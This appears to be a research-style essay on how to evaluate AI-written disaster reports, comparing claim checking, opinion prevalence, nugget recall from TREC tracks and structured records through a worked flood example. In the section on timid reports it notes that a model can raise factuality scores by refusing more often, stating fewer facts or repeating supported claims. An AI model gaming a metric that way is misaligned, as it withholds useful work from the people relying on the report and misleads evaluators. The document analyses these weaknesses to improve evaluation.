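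Some apparent conflicts disappear if the claim keeps its date. "Seven people died in the flood" conflicts with a later article that reports 12 deaths, but "seven people had died by the evening of 3 May" does not. Whoever splits the report into claims can therefore create a contradiction by dropping a few words. CompareDR tells the checker to preserve dates and qualifications, and not to count a difference in conditions as a contradiction.

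### Claims about the whole collection

No single post can support a claim about public opinion such as "most residents blamed the council". Even if someone posts "everyone here blames the council", that shows only what one person believes about the neighbours. A checker who looks for one supporting passage will therefore either reject a correct summary or accept it for a bad reason.

*FactSim* includes a small example of the first outcome. GPT-3.5 summarised reviews of a pendant and wrote that the product was recommended. No reviewer had written this, and the model inferred it from the reviews' generally positive tone. The metric counts it as a fact that the reviews don't contain, though a shopper might consider it a fair summary.

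Malon (2023), in *Automatically Evaluating Opinion Prevalence in Opinion Summarization*, proposed that an opinion in a summary should follow from many documents and not just one. The basic measure is simple:

prevalence = source texts that imply the statement ÷ all source texts

A summary's score is the average of its sentences' scores. A sentence gets zero if it repeats an earlier one, because otherwise a summary could score well by repeating the most popular opinion. It also gets zero if it is trivial, such as "it is a shoe" in a summary of shoe reviews. In a crisis report, the same rule would have to give zero to "there was a flood".

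Malon tested this on Amazon products with eight reviews each. Summaries written by people scored 0.22 to 0.24, only slightly above the 0.18 to 0.19 for sentences picked at random from the reviews. A program that chose sentences to maximise the score reached 0.47. People are evidently not very good at keeping count of opinions even across eight short texts, so a human-written summary is a poor standard for judging what hundreds of posts say.

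Prevalence still doesn't test the word "most". To test it, the checker has to count the posts on each side and decide what to divide by. Suppose a collection has 400 posts. Of these, 120 blame somebody for the flood, and 80 of those 120 blame the council. The council's share is 67 percent of the posts that assign blame but only 20 percent of all posts. If one account wrote 50 of the 80 posts and everyone else posted once, 31 of the 71 people who assign blame blame the council, or 44 percent. Whether "most residents" is right therefore depends on choices the report doesn't mention, and the posts may not even show who lives in the town.

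A language model that is given all the posts at once may misjudge whether most of them blame the council. *Oolong* (Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar skill by giving models long lists of short texts and asking, for example, which category was the most common. At 128,000 tokens, most of the models, which were largely from 2025, scored below 50 percent. They could classify the individual texts well enough but had trouble finding the relevant ones and adding up the results. Bertsch and colleagues note that, for lists like these, a system could in theory have a model label each text separately and an ordinary program count the labels. This design seems better for checking opinion claims too, and it leaves a table of labels that a person can inspect.

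Several recent methods contain parts of such a check, though most of them deal with product reviews:

- In *REFER* (2025), one model works out how often each opinion occurs in the sources, and a second compares the summary with those frequencies.
- *OpinioRAG* (2025) tests whether a statement is positive or negative in the same way as the majority of the reviews retrieved for it.
- The scoring instructions in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation* (2026) cover how common a summary makes an opinion seem, and whether any of its opinions lack support in the reviews.
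- *ConceptCarve* (2025) works on social media, where a model uses categories of posts to find those that count as evidence for a stated trend.

Another solution is to change the report so that it states how common each point is. *QQSUM* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trains a system to summarise reviews as a list of key points, each with a measure of how common it is, and scores those measures for accuracy. "80 of the 120 posts that assign blame name the council" is much easier to check and more informative than "most residents blamed the council".

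All these checks depend on sorting the posts correctly, which is hard for people too. Shi and Cocarascu (2026), in *Key Point Analysis Needs Structure Recovery*, re-examined a standard dataset in which annotators had grouped arguments on controversial topics under key points. New annotators judged that only 68.3 percent of the arguments under a key point expressed its reasoning. For groups made by Qwen3-235B, a general-purpose language model without special training for the task, the figure was 85.7 percent. The new annotators also checked arguments on one topic that had been labeled as matching no key point, and agreed with that label in only about a third of cases. Each topic had just one annotator in the first of these tests, so the exact figures are uncertain. But errors of this size could easily make a minority look like a majority, so researchers who check opinion claims by counting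 should first check a sample of the labels by hand.

### The flood report, claim by claim

The report in the flood example makes four claims:

| Claim | Evidence in the source collection | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The flood happened on 3 May | first-day article | supported |
| It hit the town | first-day article | supported |
| 7 people died | first-day article (the third-day article says 12) | supported |
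| The mayor resigned | none | not supported |

The score is 3/4. The check catches the invented resignation but not the omission of the failed dam gate, because it only examines claims that appear in the report.

The outdated death toll passes because a document in the collection says that seven people died. By the same rule, a report of 12 deaths would pass, and so would a report of 40, since one post claims that number, even though the three tolls are incompatible. A checker who looked for contradictions as well as support would notice the problem. Under CompareDR's two verdicts, a citation to the first-day article would count as supporting the claim, but the verdict based on all the evidence would probably be "contradicted". Counting only claims that no document contradicts would lower the score to 2/4.

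### Why a timid report scores well

The shorter flood report, which contains only the correct date and place, scores 2/2 on this test and beats the first report. An empty report has no claims, so its score is 0/0, which is undefined. FActScore leaves such cases out of the average. ChatGPT declined to write 14.2 percent of the biographies, and Min and colleagues presume that this improved its score. They acknowledge that a model can score higher by refusing more often or stating fewer facts.

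Repeating a supported claim can also raise the score. If the first flood report restated the date six more times and the checker didn't remove duplicates, nine of its ten claims would have support and its score would rise from 75 to 90 percent. *The CitizenQuery Benchmark* (2026), which tests answers to questions from the public, warns that scores can be gamed this way. Scores can also be inflated unintentionally. According to *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), VeriScore counts supported claims even when they are irrelevant or repeated. Filtering for relevance lowered the scores of methods that write long answers by 4 to 7 percentage points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on a more varied set of prompts.

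Defenders of the method can reply that it measures only precision, and that researchers should report recall beside it. VeriScore does this by setting an expected number of claims, K, usually the median number that a group of models produces for the same kind of task. If P is the precision and S the number of supported claims, then the recall R and the combined score F1 are:

R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1

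F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

With K set to 6, the timid flood report has a precision of 1 but a recall of 2/6, so its F1 is 0.50. The first report has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 3/6, so its F1 is 0.60. It now ranks higher, despite the invented resignation.

This stops a model from scoring well by making very few claims, but the result depends heavily on K. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* found that using a different group of models to set K could change the F1 of identical answers by more than 0.1. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* rejects this form of recall, arguing that a median is a poor estimate of how many claims an ideal answer would contain. It instead reports the number of supported claims and a separate rating of the answer's helpfulness.

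Neither solution distinguishes important claims from trivial ones. If the first flood report also gave the river's name, the day of the week and the colour of the town hall, and the articles contained all three, its F1 would rise to 0.92 even though it still left out the dam gate. A metric can penalise that omission only if someone decides in advance which facts a good report needs.

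## Third view: count how many of the important facts were reported

Researchers who count nuggets, the facts that a good report should contain, argue that a missing fact can do as much harm as a false one. If the flood report doesn't mention that the shelter is full, a relief coordinator may send more families there. Readers can check a claim they doubt, such as the mayor's resignation, but they don't know to look for a fact they have never heard of.

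If a report fails to mention that a shelter is full, checking its claims cannot reveal the omission, and few structured records would have a field for that fact. A nugget list can include anything that the report's readers need.

### How people make, weight and match nuggets

The Pyramid method, which Nenkova and Passonneau introduced in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* (2004), uses human-written summaries to decide which facts are important. Several people independently summarise the same documents. Annotators then split the summaries into small units of content and group the units that express the same fact in different words. A fact's weight is the number of summaries that contain it. A few facts usually appear in every summary and many appear in only one, which gives the pyramid its shape.

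score = total weight of the facts in the machine's summary ÷ highest total possible with the same number of facts

Suppose four people summarise the flood. All four mention the 12 deaths, three mention the dam gate and one mentions the full shelter. A machine's summary that contains only the deaths and the shelter has a total weight of 4 + 1 = 5. The highest possible total for two facts is 4 + 3 = 7, from the deaths and the dam gate, so the summary scores 5/7, or about 0.71.

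Writing several summaries for every topic takes a lot of effort. Most later work comes from TREC, an annual series of evaluations run by NIST, the US standards institute. Each TREC "track" sets one task for research teams, and NIST's assessors judge what the teams' systems produce. For a 2003 track on question answering, Voorhees divided nuggets into vital ones, which any good answer must contain, and ones that were nice to have. Only the vital nuggets counted towards recall, as Tran, McCarthy and colleagues explain in *UNH @ Rag4Reports*.

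To match nuggets, an assessor reads the machine's text and marks each nugget whose meaning it contains, whatever the wording. A TREC track that ran from 2013 to 2015 used this method for summaries of unfolding news events. A system received credit for each nugget only once and lost credit for every item that added nothing new and relevant. *CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) reports that the track matched around 20,000 sentences to 3,700 nuggets.

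### Crisis timelines in 2022 and 2023

The CrisisFACTS track applied the method to tweets, Reddit and Facebook posts, and news articles about disasters. For each day of an event, a system read a stream of roughly sentence-length items and returned a ranked list of the important developments. McCreadie and Buntain defined importance by listing what emergency responders need to know, such as casualties, infrastructure damage, people seeking shelter, shortages of food or water, and new threats to life.

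In 2022, people listed the facts for each day and then matched the systems' items to the list. Systems could lose credit for important information that the list lacked. In NIST's *CrisisFACTs Track results* for one system, about 47 percent of assessed items matched a listed fact and 22 percent were irrelevant. The other 30 percent fell into neither group and could include such missing information.

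*CrisisFACTS 2023* (Buntain, Horne and colleagues) therefore built its list of facts from the systems' output. It took up to 32 top-ranked items per system per day, merged near-duplicates and gave the result to NIST's assessors. The assessors marked facts as useful, poor (for example, missing a critical detail), redundant or lagged, meaning already included in an earlier day's summary.

Leaving out the scores attached to these labels, the two measures are roughly:

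comprehensiveness = different important facts in the timeline ÷ all important facts on that day's list

redundancy = different important facts in the timeline ÷ items in the timeline

Suppose a day's list has 20 important facts, and a timeline has ten items that are all important but cover only four of those facts. The timeline's comprehensiveness is 4/20 and its redundancy is 4/10. Despite the name, a higher redundancy score is better, because Buntain and colleagues treat it as a form of precision.

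Scores were low in both years. The 2022 system above had a comprehensiveness of 17.6 percent. In 2023, the best system in *Multi-Query Focused Disaster Summarization via Instruction-Based Prompting* (2024) averaged 16.0 percent over ten events, with a redundancy score of 49.9 percent. These systems are now far out of date, but the way the organisers built the 2023 list still matters, because the list could contain only facts that at least one system had found. If every system had missed the full shelter, none would have lost points for it.

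### News reports in 2025 and 2026

In TREC's 2025 DRAGUN track, assessors avoided this problem by researching each topic before they saw any submissions. For each of 30 news articles, systems had to write a report of up to 250 words that would help a reader judge whether the article was trustworthy. The systems could draw on 11 million web documents.

Three assessors investigated each article independently on the open web, sometimes for several hours. One of them then merged their notes into a list of up to ten questions with short answers. A question was worth 4 points if readers had to know the answer, 2 if it was good to know and 1 if it was nice to know. For an article in *The Verge* about a lawsuit against Apple, one of the 4-point questions was "What is The Verge?" Its three answers covered the site's owner, its political leaning and reliability, and its record in fact checks.

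An assessor gave a report 1 mark for each answer it supported and 0.5 for each it partly supported. If w is a question's weight, n its number of answers and m the total of the marks for those answers, the report's score is:

S = Σ (w × m ÷ n) ÷ Σ w

A report that partly supports one of the three answers about *The Verge* earns 4 × 0.5 ÷ 3 = 0.67 of the 4 points for that question. A separate score counts the answers that a report contradicts.

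*Overview of the TREC 2025 DRAGUN Track* reports that the best of the 28 submitted systems scored 0.230 for support and 0.013 for contradiction. Zhang, Smucker and Clarke conclude that the main weakness of current systems is focus rather than factuality. The evidence for poor focus is fairly strong, although the word limit and the choice of documents also lowered scores. The assessors could use any website, so some of their answers may not have been in the systems' collection.

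The evidence on factuality is weaker. A report contradicts the list only if it gets something on the list wrong, so an invented resignation would usually go unnoticed. The scoring also didn't include a check of whether the cited documents supported the report. *Resources for Automated Evaluation of Assistive RAG Systems* (Zhang, Smucker and Clarke, 2026) mentions this check as something to add in future.

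RAGTIME, another TREC track from 2025, combined nugget scoring with a check of citations. Its collection had about four million news articles from 2021 to 2024, split equally among Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Each request described a reader and what that reader wanted to know, and systems had to answer in English with citations. The scoring followed the framework of Mayfield and colleagues.

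NIST's assessors read the documents that the systems had retrieved or cited and noted the useful facts in English. They then chose the main questions a good report should answer and wrote more specific questions with accepted answers. These specific questions and their answers served as the nuggets, with an average of 16 per request. In a trial run, language models wrote the nuggets from passages the assessors had highlighted and produced an average of 146, so much of the assessors' contribution was evidently to leave facts out.

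Lawrie, MacAvaney and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track*, report two main measures:

nugget coverage = nuggets that the report contains in a supported sentence ÷ all nuggets

sentence support = sentences that their citations support ÷ all sentences

A sentence counts as supported only if each document it cites fully supports it. A correct fact with a bad citation therefore lowers both scores.

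On reports of up to 2,000 characters, the system with the highest nugget coverage, 0.232, had a sentence support of only 0.312. The system with the highest sentence support, 0.643, had a nugget coverage of 0.178. An error kept people from making about a third of the citation judgments behind these figures, so Lawrie and colleagues used GPT-5 Mini for the rest. GPT-5 Mini was strict, so full human judgments might have given somewhat higher scores.

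The organisers of RAG4Reports, a 2026 competition, reused RAGTIME's nuggets to score new systems automatically. They used Auto-ARGUE, a program that uses a language model to look for the nuggets and check the citations. The best system, by Dietz and Yang in *Crucible @ Rag4Reports*, reached a nugget coverage of 0.470, a sentence support of 0.965 and an F1 of 0.586.

In their system, a language model first writes 20 questions that a good report should answer. It then searches the documents for passages that answer them and copies these passages into the report. A version that used the same questions but paraphrased the passages covered only 0.425 of the nuggets. Dietz and Yang explain that the copied passages also contained other facts that the assessors had considered important. A string of copied passages may be tiring to read, but neither measure accounts for this.

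Auto-ARGUE gives much higher coverage scores than the assessors do. It gave one of the 2025 systems 0.498 on short reports, while the largely human scoring gave the same system 0.227. The higher scores in 2026 therefore don't show that coverage doubled from 2025.

If a language model also writes the list of nuggets, and a similar model writes the report, a high score may only mean that both models select the same facts as important. Dietz and Yang call this circularity and believe that reliable evaluation must involve human assessors. RAGTIME plans to keep people involved in 2026, with a new task in which systems propose questions and assessors compare them with the nuggets.

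### Letting a model choose and weight the facts

Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, automate the whole process and give every fact its own weight. Their method, importance-weighted recall, has five steps:

1. Search Wikipedia, the web or another source for documents relevant to the user's request.
2. Have a language model extract atomic facts from these documents, then remove duplicates.
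3. Have an LLM judge rate each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the request) and salience (how central it is to the topic).
4. Convert each rating to a scale from 0 to 1 and combine the two into an importance score. Rank the facts by this score and keep either a fixed number or all those above a threshold.
5. Have a judge decide whether the answer covers each remaining fact. The judge must be strict and may not use outside knowledge.

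If r is a fact's relevance rating and s its salience rating, then:

importance = α × (r − 1) ÷ 4 + β × (s − 1) ÷ 4

weighted recall = total importance of the covered facts ÷ total importance of all the facts kept

The researcher chooses α and β, which determine how much relevance and salience count. Jafari and colleagues set both to 1 for their combined score.

The researchers tested six models on three kinds of writing. The models were small or old by the standards of late 2026, the best known being GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. With all facts weighted equally, the best recall was 10.9 percent on biographies, 44.4 percent on questions from a benchmark called LongFact, and 8.5 percent on a mixed set of writing tasks. When the researchers took importance into account, the models covered a few highly important facts better than the full set of relevant ones.

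Jafari and colleagues also conclude that models do much better on precision than on recall. This holds for the biographies and the mixed tasks, but on LongFact three of the six models had higher recall than precision. Precision was surprisingly low on biographies, at no more than 14.1 percent. Most of the failed claims lacked support in the retrieved documents rather than contradicting them. The search probably missed many documents that would have supported true claims, and it may also have missed important facts for the reference list.

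Writing more was an inefficient way to raise recall. On LongFact, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite made about eight claims for every fact on the list and had 44.4 percent recall and 28.6 percent precision. GPT-4o-mini made about five claims per fact and had 42.6 percent recall and 38.6 percent precision.

### Coverage and faithfulness side by side

*TimeSage-EV* (Yao, Kong and colleagues, August 2026) scores coverage and faithfulness separately. The benchmark covers 60 recurring reports by public institutions, on subjects such as energy, health and the El Niño climate pattern. An AI agent receives the latest data and the institution's earlier reports, answers set questions in a structured form, and then writes a report. The correct answers come from the institution's new report, which the agent can't see.

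Each agent receives four scores from 0 to 100:

- *keypoint accuracy*: whether its structured answers are correct
- *keypoint coverage*: whether its report mentions the key points
- *faithfulness*: whether the evidence available at the time supports the report's claims
- *quality*: whether the report is clear, well organised and suited to its purpose

Measuring accuracy and coverage separately helps to locate an omission. If an agent gives the right figure in its structured answer but leaves it out of the report, it found the fact and failed to pass it on. In a crisis, for example, an agent might correctly answer that a shelter is full but leave that out of its report.

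GPT-5.4 had the highest overall score, 86.0, followed by Qwen-3.5-397B with 84.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 with 82.4. Every model scored above 92 on the easy tasks, but the best score on the hard ones, which require explanations and forecasts, was 72.7. The overall score is the average of coverage and three other scores, so a high one can still hide omissions. An agent with 60 on coverage and 95 on the other three would get 86.25, slightly more than GPT-5.4. People who depend on the reports are better off checking the coverage score separately.

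### The flood report, nugget by nugget

Suppose an assessor reads the two articles and two posts about the flood and lists five important facts.

| Nugget | Where the assessor found it | In the report? |
|---|---|---|
| The flood happened on 3 May | first-day article | yes |
| It hit the town | first-day article | yes |
| 12 people died | third-day article | no, the report gives 7 |
| A dam gate failed | third-day article | no |
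| The shelter is full | second post | no |

The report scores 2/5. This is the only one of the three tests that reveals that the report left out the shelter. Adding the river's name, the day of the week and the colour of the town hall would not raise the score, because none of these is on the list of important facts.

The invented resignation doesn't lower the score either. A contradiction score like DRAGUN's would include the wrong death toll (1/5 if all the nuggets had equal weight) but not the resignation. An evaluation that counts nuggets therefore also needs to check the report's claims, as RAGTIME does.

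The shorter report, with only the correct date and place, also scores 2/5. Combining this recall with the precision from the claim check gives the shorter report an F1 of 0.57 and the longer one 0.52. This seems fair, since the longer report adds only an outdated death toll and an invented claim.

Weighting the facts by importance changes the result slightly. Suppose a judge using the method of Jafari and colleagues gives the place and the deaths 5 for both relevance and salience. The dam gate gets 5 for relevance and 4 for salience, the date 4 and 4, and the shelter 3 and 2. With α and β set to 1, the importance scores are 2 each for the place and the deaths, 1.75 for the dam gate, 1.5 for the date and 0.75 for the shelter. The report covers 3.5 of the total 8, so its weighted recall is 0.44. A relief coordinator would probably give the shelter 5 on both scales, which would lower the result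 to 0.38.

### Nugget lists and structured records

A structured record has the same fields for every event, whereas assessors write a new list of nuggets for each one. The list can therefore include whatever made an event unusual, such as a full shelter or a company's apology. It also has no empty entries, because assessors list only facts they have found.

Records have fixed fields, which make events easier to compare. Because all their records had the same fields, Yu and colleagues could show that models did better on the time and place of a crisis than on its causes. To make the same comparison with nugget lists, a researcher would first have to sort the nuggets into categories. Records also take much less work to produce. A small language model filled in 463 of them for OPOR-Bench, while NIST's assessors completed 34 requests for RAGTIME and 30 articles for DRAGUN.

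Some tests lie between the two. Kumar's checklist of 15 kinds of information is the same for every disaster but leaves the details open. In TimeSage-EV, each institution has its own set of questions, which is reused for every new report it publishes. An aid agency could similarly keep a record with fixed fields and add a few nuggets for each event.

Where a nugget comes from also affects what its absence means. RAGTIME's assessors took their nuggets from the collection, so a system could in principle have found every one. A DRAGUN report might lack a fact because no document in the collection contained it, which would not be an omission by the definition used here.

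### Whether assessors agree on what matters

One objection to nuggets is that two careful people would write different lists, so a score measures agreement with one person's taste. There is some evidence for this in the companion task to DRAGUN's reports, where systems had to suggest the ten most important questions about each article. The best system, a commercial research tool from Perplexity, scored only 0.354 against the assessors' list. CrisisFACTS had at least two assessors label each event and used the more favourable label when they disagreed about a fact. This rule keeps facts that one assessor undervalued, but it hides how often the assessors disagreed.

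Some of this disagreement is legitimate because readers need different facts. A relief coordinator needs to know about the shelter, and an engineer about the dam gate. For this reason, every RAGTIME request described the reader, and eleven problem statements appeared twice, each time with a different reader.

People still disagree about the importance of some facts even when they know who the report is for, and the Pyramid method uses this disagreement to give more weight to facts that more people chose. DRAGUN's results suggest that the assessors' choices were not eccentric. Each system missed most of the important questions, but Zhang and colleagues found that the systems' combined questions covered a large part of the list for most articles, because the systems had missed different ones.

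Defenders can also reply that every system is scored against the same list, so one assessor's preferences affect all of them. This is a good defence of using nuggets to choose between systems, especially over many topics, but it doesn't show how bad a score of 0.23 is. Researchers could find out by having a second expert write a report and scoring it against the first expert's list. A machine's 0.23 would look much better if the second expert scored 0.40 than if they scored 0.90.

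## What counts as true when the record and the documents differ

A structured record can disagree with the articles and posts a report is based on. When it does, scoring the report against the record measures factual accuracy rather than faithfulness to those sources. Yu and colleagues still describe this score as faithfulness in the journal version of OPOR-Bench.

The difference matters whenever the record contains something the source collection doesn't. Suppose Wikipedia's editors updated the page on the invented flood months later to put the damage at 2 million euros, and the record now includes this figure.

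| Damage figure in the articles and posts | Damage figure in the report | Compared with the record | Compared with the documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | missing | nothing unsupported |
| none | 2 million, from the model's memory | right | not supported |
| 3 million, an early estimate | 3 million | wrong | supported |

The two tests disagree in every row. In the first row, the model loses points for leaving out a figure it never received. In the second row, it gains points for a hallucination, so a developer who chose models by this score might pick the one that relies most on memory. The third row is harder to judge, because a relief agency would rather have the correct figure, but the model had no evidence that the estimate would fall.

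For OPOR-Bench, Yu and colleagues used the articles that the Wikipedia page cites, so most facts in the record should also appear in an article. This is plausible for the date, the place and the death toll, which many articles repeat, but less so for facts that only one reference contains. Wikipedia's editors can also cite official reports and databases, so some facts may not appear in any news article. The researchers also ranked the articles by keywords such as the event's name, so an article on insurance losses that barely mentions the name would rank low.

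When the models write the report section by section, the prompts for the title and summary include only the news articles. Facts that appear only in social media posts are therefore unavailable for the sections that the record is used to score.

Researchers could estimate how often records and documents differ by checking every filled field in 50 records against the articles that the model received. They could then report one score for all fields and another for only the fields that the model could have filled from those articles.

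### How accurate the record is

A record also has to be right about the event, which depends on the model that filled it in and the page it read. Yu and colleagues chose GPT-4o-mini after testing models on a different task, deciding whether a post came from an ordinary user or an institution. GPT-4o-mini had a macro-F1 (the average of its F1 scores for the two categories) of 0.78, against 0.81 for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and it offered the best balance of quality and cost. This result is weak evidence of how well it extracts facts, because sorting a short post into one of two categories is quite different from finding the final death toll on a long page that mentions several.

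Better evidence comes from *Wikimpacts 1.0*, a database of 2,726 storms, floods and other climate disasters. Li, Thiery and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o to extract the facts from Wikipedia and compared the results for 156 events with human annotations. On a scale from 0 (no error) to 1, the error was 0.03 for deaths, 0.05 for timing and 0.12 for economic damage. It was higher for injuries (0.21), homelessness (0.25), damaged buildings (0.28) and displacement (0.29).

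This is encouraging for the start date and the death toll in OPOR-Bench, although GPT-4o-mini is a smaller model than GPT-4o and may make more mistakes. It isn't evidence about the causes or the parties involved, which aren't numbers a model can simply copy from a page.

A model can also correctly extract a figure from a page that is wrong. Li and colleagues matched 179 of their events with entries in EM-DAT, the disaster database where Yu and colleagues found some of the events for their own study. The two databases had the same number of deaths for only 32 of the 179 events, or 18 percent, and the same number of injuries for 7 of 77.

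The databases give different death tolls in four cases out of five, but that figure overstates how often one of them is badly wrong. A difference of one death counts as a mismatch here, and EM-DAT sometimes splits a single storm into several entries. Some pairs may also describe different events. When *The Newsworthiness of Brazilian Distress* (2026) matched peaks in news coverage with EM-DAT entries, 2 of the 24 matches were wrong. Still, a report whose death toll matches one database will often not match the other.

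EM-DAT is also an imperfect standard. *The Course of News Events* (2026) points out that researchers often treat it as the ground truth, although even the events it includes have missing data. *Retrieving Floods without Floodlights* (2026) adds that it has inclusion thresholds, such as ten deaths, and covers large events and wealthier regions better than others. These findings don't provide an error rate, because calculating one would require comparing EM-DAT with a more reliable count.

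Wikipedia has a similar bias. *Uneven Coverage of Natural Disasters in Wikipedia* (2020) found that floods were less likely to have an article if they struck countries with little capacity to cope, and much more likely to have one if they killed hundreds of people. OPOR-Bench can include only events with a Wikipedia page, so its scores may not apply to a small flood in a poor country, where an automatic report might be especially useful.

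For the disasters it does cover, Wikipedia can be fairly accurate. *Eliciting Disease Data from Wikipedia Articles* (2015) compared Wikipedia's figures on the West African Ebola epidemic with those based on World Health Organization data. Even in the worst case, the average difference was only about 19 cases and 12 deaths. Once, an editor put numbers in the wrong countries' columns at 6:27 pm, and another corrected them at 8:16 pm. If a researcher had built a record from the page between those times, the error would have stayed in the record, but rereading the page a week later would reveal it.

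A record would be easier to trust if each value came with the passage that supports it. Andreozzi and colleagues require this when models extract disasters from policy reports. Their instructions let the model use a document's title, web address and general context as hints, but not as proof that an event happened or as the source of a missing date. With these passages, a person could check a record in minutes and see whether the model had filled a gap from memory.

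### Facts that the sources never contained

Kumar measured how much of the official record a model could have found in its sources. The study, from October 2026, covers Cyclone Idai (2019), Hurricanes Irma and Maria (2017), the Puebla earthquake (2017) and the Kerala floods (2018). It compares 121 professional reports, by bodies such as OCHA and UNICEF, with 261 reports that the two DeepSeek models wrote from posts alone. The models were given either a general prompt or one that listed the kinds of information to include.

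These are the 15 kinds on Kumar's checklist, which include the report's own date and issuer. They come from 56 professional reports on Idai. A DeepSeek model labelled the information in those reports, producing 1,360 labels, and a program grouped similar labels into 382 clusters. Kumar reviewed the 25 clusters that occurred in the most reports and merged them into 15. The unreviewed clusters held 57 percent of the labels. Some of those labels concerned warnings that a figure was unconfirmed, so a report earns no credit on the checklist for saying that a death toll is uncertain.

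If s is the judge's score for each kind (1, 0.5 or 0) and m is the number of kinds for which the judge returned a usable answer, the report's completeness is:

C = Σ s ÷ m

If a report has 11 kinds present, two partly present and two absent, its score is (11 + 1) ÷ 15 = 0.80. If the judge's answer on one of the absent kinds is unusable, Kumar drops that kind instead of counting it as zero, so the score becomes 12 ÷ 14 = 0.86.

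Professional reports don't contain everything on the list, so Kumar uses their average score for each disaster as the ceiling instead of 1. On Idai, the best machine reports scored slightly above that ceiling (0.827 against 0.821), but the 95 percent interval for the difference runs from -0.049 to 0.059, so the result isn't evidence that the machine reports were better.

There are also reasons to suspect that the professionals were ahead. GPT-5.6 Luna gave their reports 0.845 and the best machine reports 0.819, and the other two judges also scored the professionals highest. All the judges read only the first 20,000 characters of each report, and 30 of the 56 professional reports on Idai were longer than that. When Kumar had Gemini 3.7 Flash read 12 long reports on the three main disasters in full, their average score rose by 0.056, about nine times the machines' lead. However, the list favoured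 the professionals because it came from the same Idai reports that set the ceiling.

The machine reports do much worse in the comparison of figures. The program searched the machine reports, the official reports and all the posts of that day. It ignored dates, converted expressions such as "2 million", and otherwise required an exact match, so "about 600" would not match 602.

| Disaster | Completeness of professional reports | Official figures found in machine reports | Official figures found in the posts | Machine figures found in the posts |
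|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idai | 0.821 | 11.0% | 14.3% | 85.4% |
| Irma | 0.709 | 5.4% | 14.3% | 90.1% |
| Maria | 0.717 | 8.9% | 19.6% | 85.8% |

The fourth column is an estimate of source availability, but exact matching can miss a figure that a post words differently and can pair figures that count different things.

Kumar checked samples of the matches and absences by hand, which allows a rough correction for Idai. About 16 percent of the apparent matches (4 of 25) were real, and about 10 percent of the apparent absences (5 of 50) were wrong:

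source availability ≈ 0.143 × 0.16 + 0.857 × 0.10 ≈ 0.11

So the posts contained roughly one official figure in nine. Most of this estimate comes from figures that the program missed, so we can learn little from the raw 14.3 percent. The samples were small and may not represent Idai well. Putting the ends of Kumar's error intervals into the same formula gives a range of about 4 to 24 percent. Even at 24 percent, the posts would lack about three quarters of the official figures, and no model could have reported those without another source.

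The similarity between this 11 percent and the 11.0 percent of official figures in the machine reports doesn't show that the models found nearly everything there was to find. The 11.0 percent includes chance matches, so the true share is probably lower. The models also read at most 400 posts per day, whereas Kumar's program searched all of them, so some figures available that day were missing from the source collection.

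The machine reports were consistently less likely to give their own date, issuing organisation, report number and authority. On this item, the professionals scored 0.200 to 0.458 higher than the best machine reports in all 12 combinations of disaster and judge. Kumar's explanation is that a social media post is not the document that establishes who issued a report. Other gaps varied much more. With GPT-5.6 Luna as judge, the professionals scored 0.288 higher on displacement for Idai, but the difference almost disappeared for Irma and Maria.

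The posts don't contain most of this missing information, so its absence is not an omission in the sense used here. Readers still need to know how old the information is and who stands behind it. The software that collects the posts has the date of the last one and can print it automatically, but the issuing office has to supply its own name and authority.

These results come from one kind of source collection. The posts came from a labelled sample of about 77,000 English-language tweets out of about 24 million, and the models had no news articles, which often quote official figures. A report based on OPOR-Bench's articles would probably include many more of the facts in its reference. The list of 15 kinds also mainly reflects the habits of OCHA, which wrote 44 of the 56 reports it was based on.

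Kumar recommends that anyone who scores reports written from social media posts state what share of the reference facts the posts contain. This would help OPOR-Bench too. In the flood example, the record would now have five fields: the date, the place, the deaths, the cause and the damage of 2 million euros. The documents contain all of these except the damage, so source availability is 4/5. The report gets only the date and the place right, so it scores 2/5 on the full record and 2/4 on the fields that its sources could have filled.

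### Figures that change over time

A record usually has one death toll, while the source documents may give several as the count changes. A report on the first day of the flood should say that seven people died, because nobody yet knew of the other five. Kumar avoids this problem by comparing each machine report with official reports from the same day. OPOR-Bench has one record per event and posts from up to a month afterwards, so it is reasonable to expect the final toll there as long as an article gives it.

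Even a death toll recorded as final may later change. For the 2021 floods in Western Europe, Li and colleagues extracted a total of 243 deaths from Wikipedia. The page's later figures for the five countries where people died add up to 239. A report that gives 239 would be marked wrong against a record made from the earlier page.

One solution is to store a range in the record. Li and colleagues convert a phrase such as "more than 200 deaths" into the range 201 to 301 and mark the value as approximate. A range prevents a judge from penalizing small revisions, but it also lets careless errors through. With this range, a report of 290 deaths would pass even if every article said 243.

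Storing a date with each value would be more precise. The flood record could contain a death toll of 7 on 3 May and 12 on 5 May. A checker could then accept "7 people had died by the evening of 3 May" as accurate and note separately that the later toll is missing. An undated "7 people died" in a report written on 6 May would be wrong.

Professional reports already date and attribute their information. In the 56 reports on Idai, Kumar counted 395 phrases that date information and 413 that attribute it to someone, or about seven of each per report. A sentence such as "Twelve people had died by 5 May, according to the civil protection agency" stays true when the toll rises, and the reader can see how old the figure is. OPOR-Bench's scoring rules give no credit for this, so a model that always dates its figures may score no better than one that never does.

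Two sources can disagree at the same moment, and dates don't help then. The police may count only the bodies they have found while a hospital association includes missing people. A record with a single field for deaths can hold only one of the numbers or some combination of them. A report that gives both, with their sources, is faithful and probably more useful, but a judge who compares it with one number may call it imprecise. If the difference comes from definitions, the record needs separate fields for the confirmed dead and the missing. If the sources disagree about the same quantity, the record should keep both values, and the judge should accept a report that explains the disagreement.

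### Whether to repeat, attribute or drop a rumour

In the flood example, one post claims that 40 people died. Repeating this as a fact is the worst option, so a model should either attribute the claim to a user or leave it out.

Mukherjee, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2021), in *MTLTS*, leave rumours out. Their system reads the replies to each tweet, because other users often support, deny or question a claim, and estimates how likely the tweet is to be credible. It also estimates how much the tweet belongs in a summary. Tweets need more than 0.5 on both estimates to remain in the running, and the system then combines the two:

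score = κ × importance + (1 − κ) × credibility

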